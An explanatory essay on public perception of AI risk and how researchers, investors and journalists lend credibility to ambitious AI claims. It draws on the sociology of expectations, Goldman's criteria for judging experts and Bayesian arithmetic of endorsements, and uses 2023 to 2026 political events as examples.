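# Public perception of AI risk, and how researchers and investors make ambitious AI claims seem credible

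## What is claimed about AI, who claims it and why outsiders find it hard to check

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do what people use intelligence for and to the effort to build them. Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies have predicted that AI will soon outdo people at nearly everything, to enormous benefit, and that it might kill everyone. Often the same person has made both predictions. Scientists, investors and politicians have repeated or mocked these predictions, but almost nobody who hears them can test them. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) wrote that all outsiders can do is "listen to the experts as they make educated guesses".

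### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work a person can, but definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at about the level of the median human. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can do, which is a much higher bar if "a human" includes specialists such as surgeons and tax lawyers. Surveys of experts have often used the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person.

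Superintelligence is a higher level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), defines it as any mind that far exceeds human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term refers to the AI's effect rather than its abilities, so a system that automated only office work might qualify without being AGI, and an AGI would not qualify if it were never used outside the laboratory. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

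These definitions are less precise than they seem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues against "human-level" in particular, because people differ enormously in schooling, culture and access to tools, there is no standard list of tasks for comparing them, and nobody has agreed how to combine different abilities into one score. Two observers can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

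Companies and politicians can then redefine these terms to suit their interests. *AI populism's safety problem*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, as saying that superintelligence is really about whether models deliver "product value for the millions of enterprises" that rely on his company. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that President Trump went further in September 2026, announcing that official US documents would call AI in general "super intelligence". Under that definition, a law banning superintelligence would ban all AI, including spam filters.

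The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, says that unclear definitions and dates make AGI claims hard to contest. That seems right, though the same vagueness also lets sceptics demand more each time a system meets their standard.

### Claims about the present, the future and the danger

Claims about what AI systems do now are in principle the easiest to check. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Someone with access to the company's records could find out what it means by "leads" and count the work that qualifies, but outsiders don't have that access.

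Claims about what systems will do are hard to check for a different reason, because the evidence arrives late. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) set both statements beside the doubts of university researchers. In a recording that Hendrix (2026) played to his guests in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Elon Musk gave firmer dates, predicting that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or at the latest 2027, and smarter than all humans together by about 2030 or 2031. A date makes a forecast easier to check, but without an agreed test of "smarter", the forecaster can still deny having been wrong.

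Claims about danger are the hardest to check. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A safety researcher leaving Anthropic gave more than 10% within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The two figures are not directly comparable, since only the second has a deadline. Events can't usefully settle either one. Someone who gave 10% should still expect humanity to probably survive the ten years, so survival would be little evidence against the estimate, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check it.

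Such numbers also combine several judgements that the reader can't see. Bess breaks the problem into nested questions, among them whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether humans will build one, how suddenly it would overtake them and whether it would be malevolent. If catastrophe requires four steps, each depending on the one before, someone who gives every step a probability of 0.9 will put the overall risk at 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while someone who gives every step 0.6 will put it at about 13%. They disagree only moderately about each step, but in a newspaper their views will sound very far apart.

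### Who is speaking, what they can see and what they gain

Company leaders see the most evidence, including unreleased models, failed experiments and internal test results, and the public learns mainly what the companies choose to publish about it. These leaders also have the most to gain from being believed. Barfield observes that predictions of AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion. A company with those results needs investors who believe in its long-term prospects. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning the largest share sale in history, which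 would speed up the technology it warned about.

Employees can see some of what outsiders can't, but they can risk their jobs by speaking candidly. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, one of whom believed it was because they had put safety before the company's near-term interests. A warning that costs the speaker a salary is better evidence of sincerity than one that accompanies a share offering, though a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

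Academic researchers work mostly from published papers and from models that anyone can use, because few universities can afford to train the largest systems. Their rewards are grants, students, reputation and attention from governments. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that universities short of money have set up AI safety centres and so lend "scholarly authority to speculative fiction". He does not apply the point to academics who doubt the companies' claims, but they have incentives too. A professor whose own method differs from the companies' gains if the companies' method fails. Professors are also divided. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told AFP that enlarging language models would not produce human-level AI, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, warn of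 the dangers of powerful systems.

Self-selection may explain some of the gap between companies and universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies betting on them. If so, company staff were sincerely optimistic before they were hired, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because people with doubts were less likely to apply.

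Venture investors invest in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to return many times their cost. Before investing, they can ask a company for private accounts and demonstrations. Afterwards, they gain when the next investor believes in the company enough to pay a higher price. Some also have an interest in how AI is regulated. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started the political fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the fund's aim as discouraging AI regulation.

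The warnings also have financial backing. Philanthropists who identify with effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by careful calculation, have paid for much research on AI safety. They have little information that academics lack, but they gain influence over which problems scientists and governments take up. They are not fully independent of the AI companies. Transformer reported in 2026 that Anthropic employees planned to give away billions, some of which might go to nonprofits close to the movement. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which raises political money for AI safety.

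Journalists depend on companies for access and on readers for clicks, and both pressures encourage them to report startling claims. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who co-founded a research group on hype, told Hendrix that a reporter who writes up a big claim by Altman for clicks is already contributing to the hype. He added that critics contribute too, because attacking a claim also publicises it.

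Critics gain attention, and they can also overstate. Andreu Belsunces, a co-founder of the same group, said in that conversation that almost half of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025 depended on or was related to AI. No national accounts support this, and he may have meant half of GDP growth.

Most people see the chatbot on their phone, their electricity bill and perhaps a data centre (a building full of computers for AI) being built nearby. They can judge those things for themselves. They gain nothing in particular by persuading others, but they lose out if they believe the wrong side.

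### Hype, credibility and legitimacy

Hype is promotion that raises expectations of a technology above what the available evidence supports. Bareis's group treats it as collective, with executives starting it and investors, reporters and audiences passing it on. Credibility is how ready an audience is to believe a claim or a speaker, whether or not the claim is true. Legitimacy is acceptance as a proper subject for research, funding or policy.

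Legitimacy and credibility often occur together, but a claim can have legitimacy without much credibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh remarked that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, we would put some time into planning for it. Similarly, someone can think AGI by 2030 is improbable and still think a ministry should employ somebody to plan for it.

A claim is hype when it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, but it may still turn out to be true. Suppose a founder announces that her program will pass a medical examination within a year, when all she has is a demonstration that fails half the time. A careful professor, using the best tests available, predicts that it will not. If the program passes, the professor was wrong, but the founder's claim was still hype because her evidence did not support it. The program could also fail, and only a study of many cases would show which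 outcome is more common.

### How the claims moved into politics, 2023 to 2026

The ideas predate the AI companies. O'Sullivan traces them from mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s through internet forums to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he thinks made them academically respectable. They reached a general audience in 2023. Senior researchers endorsed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and, according to a somewhat bitter account in the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, AI companies spent the year professing deep concern about safety and support for regulation.

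Both the promises and the warnings then grew more specific. In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on the good that "powerful AI" could do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* ranks it among the most concrete accounts of the benefits. In December 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that smarter-than-human AI would be deadly, published *The Problem*, which warns that building it this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". By July 2025 Meta had a team named for superintelligence, and Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* mentions it as ordinary company news.

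AI risk became a central political issue within about two weeks in September 2026. The leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump answered that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses of parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

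On 22 September, Trump rejected international supervision of AI at the United Nations and likened the safety warnings to those about climate change (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until rules were in place. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Even the White House shifted somewhat. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including loss of control over models.

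Before the US midterm elections of 3 November, Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, as Curi (2026) describes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. An advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. The Democrats won heavily. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, and few voters had named it as their main concern. Data centres also raise bills and take up land, so a vote against one is weak evidence that the voter believes AI could cause human extinction.

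### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Some of what sounded like fantasy in 2023 is now routine. Current models do very well at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and companies sell them as agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps instead of answering a single question. In September 2026 security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than fourteen times that of a year earlier, so many customers find its models worth paying for.

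AI's abilities remain uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* calls them "jagged" and lists long-term memory storage and speed among the weak points. Still, AI can now do enough that "this sounds like science fiction" is a poor reason for disbelief, though that doesn't prove that superintelligence is close or that it would be dangerous.

### Three questions for the evidence

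Three questions about ambitious AI claims need separate answers. The first is whether researchers and investors make these claims more credible or gather around claims that people already believe. The second is whether the public responds to their backing or forms its opinions from chatbots, films and electricity bills. The third is whether the claims they back prove correct more often than other claims. How many people an endorsement persuades does not show whether it is good evidence that a claim is true.

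## Theory: how a promise about a technology comes to be believed

Since the early 1990s, sociologists have studied how engineers, firms and governments decide which new technologies to take seriously before anyone can know whether they will work. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how statements about a technology's future attract money, people and rules in the present. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes promises as part of research and innovation itself. On this view, researchers and investors join in because others seem convinced, and by joining they give more people a reason to be convinced.

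### The promise-requirement cycle

In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) argued that people who work on a technology convert promises into requirements. In one case, membrane technology for filtering liquids and gases, he found that engineers wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding, and often didn't start from a problem. Each firm that entered the field made the others more afraid of missing out. One interviewee took van Lente's research as a sign that membranes mattered, because someone at a university was now writing their history.

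The cycle starts with a promise, usually a broad one. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, pledged to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Investors, engineers and officials can each interpret such a pledge as they like.

If enough people find the promise credible, they give the work a protected space, a period in which it receives money and staff without having to show the results they would expect from an ordinary product. Hanna says in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. AGI was probably only part of the reason for the ban. Its supporters also objected to having to follow fifty different sets of rules, a concern that does not depend on AGI. The Senate removed the ban, so this protection never took effect.

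The people who provide the protection then ask what exactly they will get in return. Promoters answer with a more specific promise, which becomes a requirement that others can hold them to. Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era*, an essay from a venture investment firm, recalls two narrower statements by Altman, that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and that AI agents would begin to "join the workforce" in 2025. An employer can tell whether an agent does a job, so the second statement can be checked in a way that a promise to benefit all of humanity cannot.

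Funders and colleagues then judge progress by milestones, which in AI are mostly new models. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) describes how the dates forecast for transformative AGI became much earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In the second half of 2025, the forecasts moved to later dates than before those models appeared. METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is a reason to move the forecasts earlier again. So people do check the promise against results, but they have trouble deciding what the results mean.

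When results fall short or expectations run too far ahead, promoters repair the promise. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Altman wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told his followers to expect less. He lowered expectations for the coming month but did not change the larger promise in his statement about knowing how to build AGI, published only weeks earlier. Promoters can also repair a promise by redefining it. Suleyman defines superintelligence in terms of product value for businesses, which is much easier to deliver than a mind that far exceeds human thinking.

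If the repair fails, backers withdraw. Audétat gives the example of gene therapy, whose bold promises met a "cold shower" in 2000. The field rarely disappears, but it loses attention and money. Its promoters seldom have to answer for their claims unless fraud is proven, as it was at the blood-testing company Theranos. If the repair succeeds, the cycle starts again. Audétat notes that the result can be far from the original promise, as long as it convinces funders to pay for another round.

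### What hype does, and who judges it

Van Lente returned to the subject in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, and later writers credit him with identifying three functions of hype. Hype gives a technology legitimacy, so that a professor can propose a project on it without embarrassment. It gives direction, by telling people which approaches to try first. It also lets people who have never met coordinate, so that a chip maker, an electricity company and a university can each invest on the assumption that the others will.

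These functions have drawbacks. When a promise directs a field towards one approach, the others lose money and students, which matters a great deal if LeCun is right that enlarging language models will not lead to human-level AI. Legitimacy also brings obligations, because people who have vouched for a technology will expect results.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this theory to two essays from late 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", and finds that they use much the same rhetorical strategy to present a future with AGI. A close reading can show how Altman and Amodei try to persuade readers, but not how many readers they persuaded.

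The innovation researchers Bakker and Budde divide the people involved into enactors, who build and promote a technology, and selectors, who decide whether to fund, adopt or endorse it. How far hype spreads depends heavily on how carefully selectors check the enactors' claims. In AI, the same people often play both roles. An investor is a selector before investing, but afterwards benefits when more people believe in the technology. A scientist who assesses a company's claims may later join its staff. Outsiders who still think of these people as selectors will mistake their promotion for impartial assessment.

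Some promises also stay believable longer than others. Ruef and Markard, who studied fuel cells, distinguish three levels of expectation. Expectations about a single project change quickly, those about a whole field last longer, and those about the technology's role in society last longest. For AI, the three might be that a particular model will handle a company's accounts, that larger models will lead to AGI, and that machines will one day do most intellectual work. If the model gets the accounts wrong, the company may cancel its contract without anyone giving up the other two beliefs. This is reasonable up to a point, since one bad product is weak evidence about a whole field. But someone who never counts failed projects against the broader beliefs has made those beliefs impossible to refute.

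### Fictional expectations, bubbles and the business of hype

The sociologist Jens Beckert explains why serious investors act on such stories. When a technology is really new, they have no past record from which to calculate its chances, so they imagine a future and act as if it will come about. Beckert calls these imagined futures fictional expectations, though he doesn't mean that they are false. A business plan, like a novel, describes events that haven't happened, in enough detail for the reader to go along with them, but the investor eventually finds out whether they do happen.

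*The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) summarises Beckert's book *Imagined Futures* and lists coordination first among the effects of fictions about the future. A shared fiction can coordinate even people who privately doubt it. For example, an electricity company can build a power station for data centres without believing in AGI, as long as it believes that the data centres' owners do.

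Hype can feed a bubble, but the two are different. In a bubble, the price of an asset rises far above its value and then collapses. The economic historians Kindleberger and Aliber say the rise lasts 15 to 40 months. Buyers in a bubble don't need to believe any promise about the technology, as long as they expect someone else to pay more. Hype is about expectations and may involve no market, as when a researcher exaggerates in a grant application. It can end in a crash, fade slowly or turn out to be justified. A crash in AI shares would therefore show that investors had paid too much, but not whether AGI was coming.

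Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who have spent years observing the technology industry, argue that hype has become a managed business. They call this "tamed" hype, whereas most of this literature treats hype as something that charismatic founders start and nobody controls. Their main example is Gartner, a firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy. In 1995 its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the "hype cycle", a curve on which expectations for a technology climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then partly recover. Fenn meant it as a warning to buyers, but companies now use it to time their purchases. Technology firms also hire specialists to prepare them for meetings with analysts. These specialists tell their clients to avoid phrases such as "game changer", which experienced analysts take as a sign that a firm has little to show.

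Pollock and Williams draw their evidence mainly from the market for business technology, where buyers pay analysts to question vendors' claims. The head of a famous AI company can bypass analysts and address millions of people. Pollock and Williams accept that untamed hype still thrives, and they have found little more than anecdotes to suggest that tamed hype restrains it. Their smaller point, that people in the industry know how hype works, is more convincing. Foundation Capital, an investor, writes that "narrative, capability, and capital form a self-reinforcing flywheel", and recommends making use of it. This is close to the pattern van Lente found among membrane engineers.

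### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), whose earlier work was on nuclear missile guidance, argues that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among its committed users, such as managers and officials who depend on it and read about it in summaries. Uncertainty is high among the makers, who know how much judgement went into each test result, and among outsiders who distrust the institution or prefer a rival technology. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect confidence in a technology to rise with knowledge of it.

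If AI follows MacKenzie's pattern, investors and corporate customers should be more certain about it than either engineers or university critics. But optimists may be more likely to join AI companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested, which would make the makers more confident than MacKenzie's graph predicts. The heads of these companies are also hard to place on the graph because they both make and sell the technology.

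The other complication is that confidence in AI can mean either trust that it will perform as its designers intend, which was MacKenzie's concern, or belief that it will become very capable. A safety researcher at an AI company may have very little trust of the first kind precisely because she expects the models to become powerful. She fits the graph as someone who doubts that AI can be controlled, though she may be more certain than any of her colleagues that it will become very capable. In either case, the graph shows only how sure people feel, not whether they are right.

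### Five ways to judge an expert

When two experts disagree, a novice without the time or ability to learn the field has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) lists five sources of evidence they can use to make this choice with good reason.

Goldman starts with the experts' own arguments. Most of their premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that a novice has no way to check them. But a novice can watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that it is easy to confuse with polish. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is less hopeful, and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

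Agreement among other experts is the second source. People are impressed when many experts agree, but Goldman shows that the number matters only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. If a thousand followers simply accept what their guru says, they and the guru count as one opinion. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

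Third, a novice can look at how others in the field rate an expert, including through degrees, posts and prizes. Goldman regards these as another form of agreement, since the people who award a qualification are confirming that the candidate has mastered what they consider basic. Hinton's and Bengio's honours are good evidence that they understand neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. Any forecast of catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies will behave as these programs improve, and the honours are weaker evidence that Hinton and Bengio can predict that.

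The fourth source is the expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid for studies of their better drugs, so the gap does not measure dishonesty. Even so, a favourable report is not very informative if the sponsor almost never gets an unfavourable one. Looking at interests is of limited help in disputes over AI, because people who promote the technology, people who warn about it and sceptics all have something to gain.

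Goldman thinks the last source, the expert's track record, may be the best. Some statements that only experts can judge now will be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. An expert who keeps getting such things right must know something others don't. Track records can help people judge claims about AI that have a date and a clear test, but not claims about extinction, and a person with an excellent record of predicting test scores may still be poor at predicting what societies will do with the technology.

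Levy's main objection is that novices lack the expertise needed to use these criteria properly. His best example is independence. Scientists constantly and rightly rely on one another, so agreement in a healthy field never comes from people working alone. Opponents of climate science call its consensus "groupthink". To show that they are wrong, a novice would need to know how much climate scientists ought to defer to one another, which only someone who knows the field can judge. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Whether someone sees agreement among AI companies' staff as informed or as herding will then depend on whether they already trust the companies.

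This objection seems right about arguments and agreement. It applies less to interests and track records, because a novice can often find out who owns shares in which companies and whether a dated prediction came true.

### The arithmetic of an endorsement

Goldman's point about independence rests on probability theory, which also shows how much an endorsement should raise our confidence in a claim. Suppose 1,000 founders each make an ambitious claim, and 100 of the claims are true. Someone who knows nothing else should give each claim a 10% probability of being true. A professor then endorses 80% of the true claims (80) and 40% of the false ones (360). Of the 440 claims she endorses, 80 are true, or about 18%, so her endorsement nearly doubles the probability that a claim is true, but the claim is still probably false.

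A second professor endorses 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. He therefore endorses 80 true claims and 720 false ones, so a claim he endorses has a 10% chance of being true, the same as before. Even if he is brilliant, famous and sincere, his endorsement carries no information because he endorses true and false claims at the same rate.

The general rule is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

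odds after the endorsement = odds before × (share of true claims endorsed ÷ share of false claims endorsed)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 2 for the first professor and 1 for the second. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so an endorsement from the first professor doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is again 18%. If five people with the same likelihood ratio as hers judge a claim independently and all endorse it, their ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The odds become 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%.

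If the other four copied the first, the ratio stays at 2 and the probability at 18%. This is true even if they copy her only some of the time. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if he is just as likely to follow another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Such a follower's agreement adds no evidence, whether he agrees in 80% of cases or 40%. A colleague adds evidence if he reads the professor's reasons, looks for mistakes and would sometimes have refused to agree.

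The table applies the rule to listeners with different initial beliefs. The selective endorser in the fourth row endorses 20% of true claims and 2% of false ones.

| What the listener learns | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endorser who backs 80% of true and 40% of false claims | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| One endorser who backs 80% of both | 1% | 10% | 50% |
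| Five independent endorsers of the first kind | 24% | 78% | 97% |
| One very selective endorser | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| Five independent endorsements of the first kind and three refusals | 1% | 12% | 54% |

The selective endorser doesn't endorse most of the true claims, but her endorsement is stronger evidence than endorsements from three of the first kind, because she so rarely backs a false claim. The last row shows why it matters who reports the endorsements. A founder who asks eight professors and names only the five who agreed will leave listeners 78% confident when they should be 12% confident. The columns show that two people can hear the same five endorsements and both reason correctly, yet one reaches 24% and the other 97%.

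These percentages are unknown for real endorsers. The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had read many of the same papers and in some cases trained one another, so their signatures are stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than the same number of independent opinions. Venture investors have a reason to back many claims that turn out to be false. If a success would return fifty times the stake, an investor who backs claims with a 10% chance of success will get back five times the stake on average. An honest and shrewd investor can therefore back such claims even though nine out of ten will fail. Only records of what investors backed and what happened next can show how well they tell good claims from bad.

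### How well the theory fits

Audétat points to two kinds of case that van Lente's cycle does not explain. Some promises produce results but lose their funding anyway, because they don't attract venture investors or because they threaten established interests. Others keep their funding without producing the promised breakthroughs, as if promoters could postpone the requirement to deliver forever. Audétat explains these cases by arguing that promises also need popularity, which can come from fear as easily as from enthusiasm. For example, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's optimistic 1923 lecture on the future of biology owes its fame to *Brave New World*, in which Aldous Huxley mocked its promises. The idea that fear can make a promise popular is one source of the argument that companies' warnings about AI serve as marketing.

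There is some evidence that enthusiasm for a technology depends on more than the state of the technology. Audétat describes a study by the sociologist Ulrike Felt of how four countries received the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. Although the science was the same everywhere, newspapers in the United States wrote about technological dreams and a race with Japan, while those in Switzerland, where the discovery was made, Germany and Austria were more interested in technical details. Felt attributes the difference to American universities' need for public support to keep their public funding. Four countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how their newspapers usually report.

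*Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) followed the conversion of plant matter into gas for energy from the late 1970s through two cycles of hype and disappointment. Expectations responded mainly to changes in the surrounding context and much less to technical progress or earlier expectations. This fits poorly with the milestone step of the cycle, in which people are supposed to revise a promise in light of results. However, the study covers only one technology, in a sector where fuel prices and government policy can change a project's prospects without any change in the machinery.

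Belief in a prediction can also affect whether it comes true. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, though ten years later he told an interviewer that practical uses of atomic science might take centuries. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933, and according to Audétat it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that such a bomb had to be built before the Nazis built one. If AGI needs money and talent, a promise that attracts them becomes more likely to come true, even if it went beyond the evidence when it was made. Conversely, if governments believe a warning and act on it, they may prevent the disaster, and the person who gave the warning will then look like an alarmist.

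The theory's main weakness is that it fits successes and failures equally well. The human genome project went through the cycle and produced the genome. Gene therapy went through it, collapsed in 2000 and later produced approved treatments. Many other fields on Audétat's list of those that followed the cycle, such as blockchain and cultured meat, have delivered much less than promised. Sociologists of expectations often set aside whether a promise is true so that they can study how belief spreads without judging it in advance. That is sensible, but critics of AI sometimes treat the findings as if they were evidence against the claims. If true and false promises are about equally likely to attract backers, money and protection in this way, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and someone who learns only that a claim about AI has followed van Lente's cycle should believe it about as much as before.

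## Analysis of texts: the critics' case and the replies

Most of the evidence in arguments about AI hype comes from texts. Researchers have read manifestos, interviews, company web pages and newspapers to see how people promote AI or warn about it. Texts are easy to collect and anyone can check a quotation, but readers can disagree about what a quotation proves.

### AGI as "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype about AGI differs from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype forms around a product or breakthrough and fades when the results promised for the near future don't arrive. In what he calls deep hype, the promise is to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show today that it has failed, and investors can keep funding it.

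He analyzes statements by prominent people in the AGI debate, including blog posts by Altman, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, open letters and testimony to the US Senate. He sorts them by nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what AGI would be used for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. He says that in each area promoters offer a "sociotechnical fiction" in place of knowledge, an imagined thing that people treat as fact because it comes from scientists and engineers.

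He also says that venture capital speculates in four ways:

- Imaginatively, by picturing industries that don't exist yet.
- Financially, by funding companies that have no profits but might grow very fast.
- Technologically, by betting on machines that nobody has built.
- Ethically, by backing projects that claim to protect humanity's future, such as AI safety, so that investors appear as guardians of the species.

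Ethical speculation is the most interesting of these, because it would explain why an investor might welcome talk of catastrophe.

The paper is theoretical, and Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, some of which he found with ChatGPT's help, so the pattern may be common or rare. Some of his examples also count against him because the predicted dates are close. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Such forecasts, like Musk's predictions, are hard to check because there is no agreed test for AGI.

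A larger problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If AGI is impossible, everyone who promises it is exaggerating, but nobody can find out whether it is by reading the promises. He cites researchers who think current methods can't produce AGI and others who think language models have already achieved it.

### How ChatGPT became a sensation

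In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied the excitement about chatbots between November 2022 and August 2024. He read the web pages of six chatbots, including archived versions, and statements by 17 famous figures, among them Altman, Musk, Hinton, Bengio and Bostrom. He also searched the New York Times and narrowed the 866 results by hand to 86 articles. He marked recurring metaphors and stories and interpreted how they fitted together.

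Bareis finds four building blocks. The first is "strategic ignorance", in which companies presented programs that predict likely words as stores of knowledge. OpenAI, for example, invited users on its welcome page to "Ask me anything". The second is "the weird and eerie", the alarm over uncanny behaviour, as when Microsoft's chatbot urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. The third is "the battle", the story of technology giants fighting for survival. The fourth is "crossing the line of the normal", the talk of apocalypse or near-religious salvation. This talk peaked in 2023 with two open letters, one calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and the other warning of extinction.

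His most useful finding is that the newspaper used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper's reporters that the word "race" sometimes worried him. This supports the view that hype is collective and that companies don't control all of it.

Other details fit less well. Bareis notes that the welcome pages of Google's, IBM's and Mistral's chatbots avoided exaggerated promises, so half of his six companies didn't do what the first block describes. Because his definition of hype requires the promised development to be implausible, he also could not have found that some of the excitement was justified. His examples of hype include Bill Gates's remark in March 2023 that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet, which seems a fairly ordinary opinion at the end of 2026.

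### What newspapers printed before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) relied more on counting than on interpretation. The researchers collected 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, such as whether an article stressed benefits or costs. The students' agreement was high, generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

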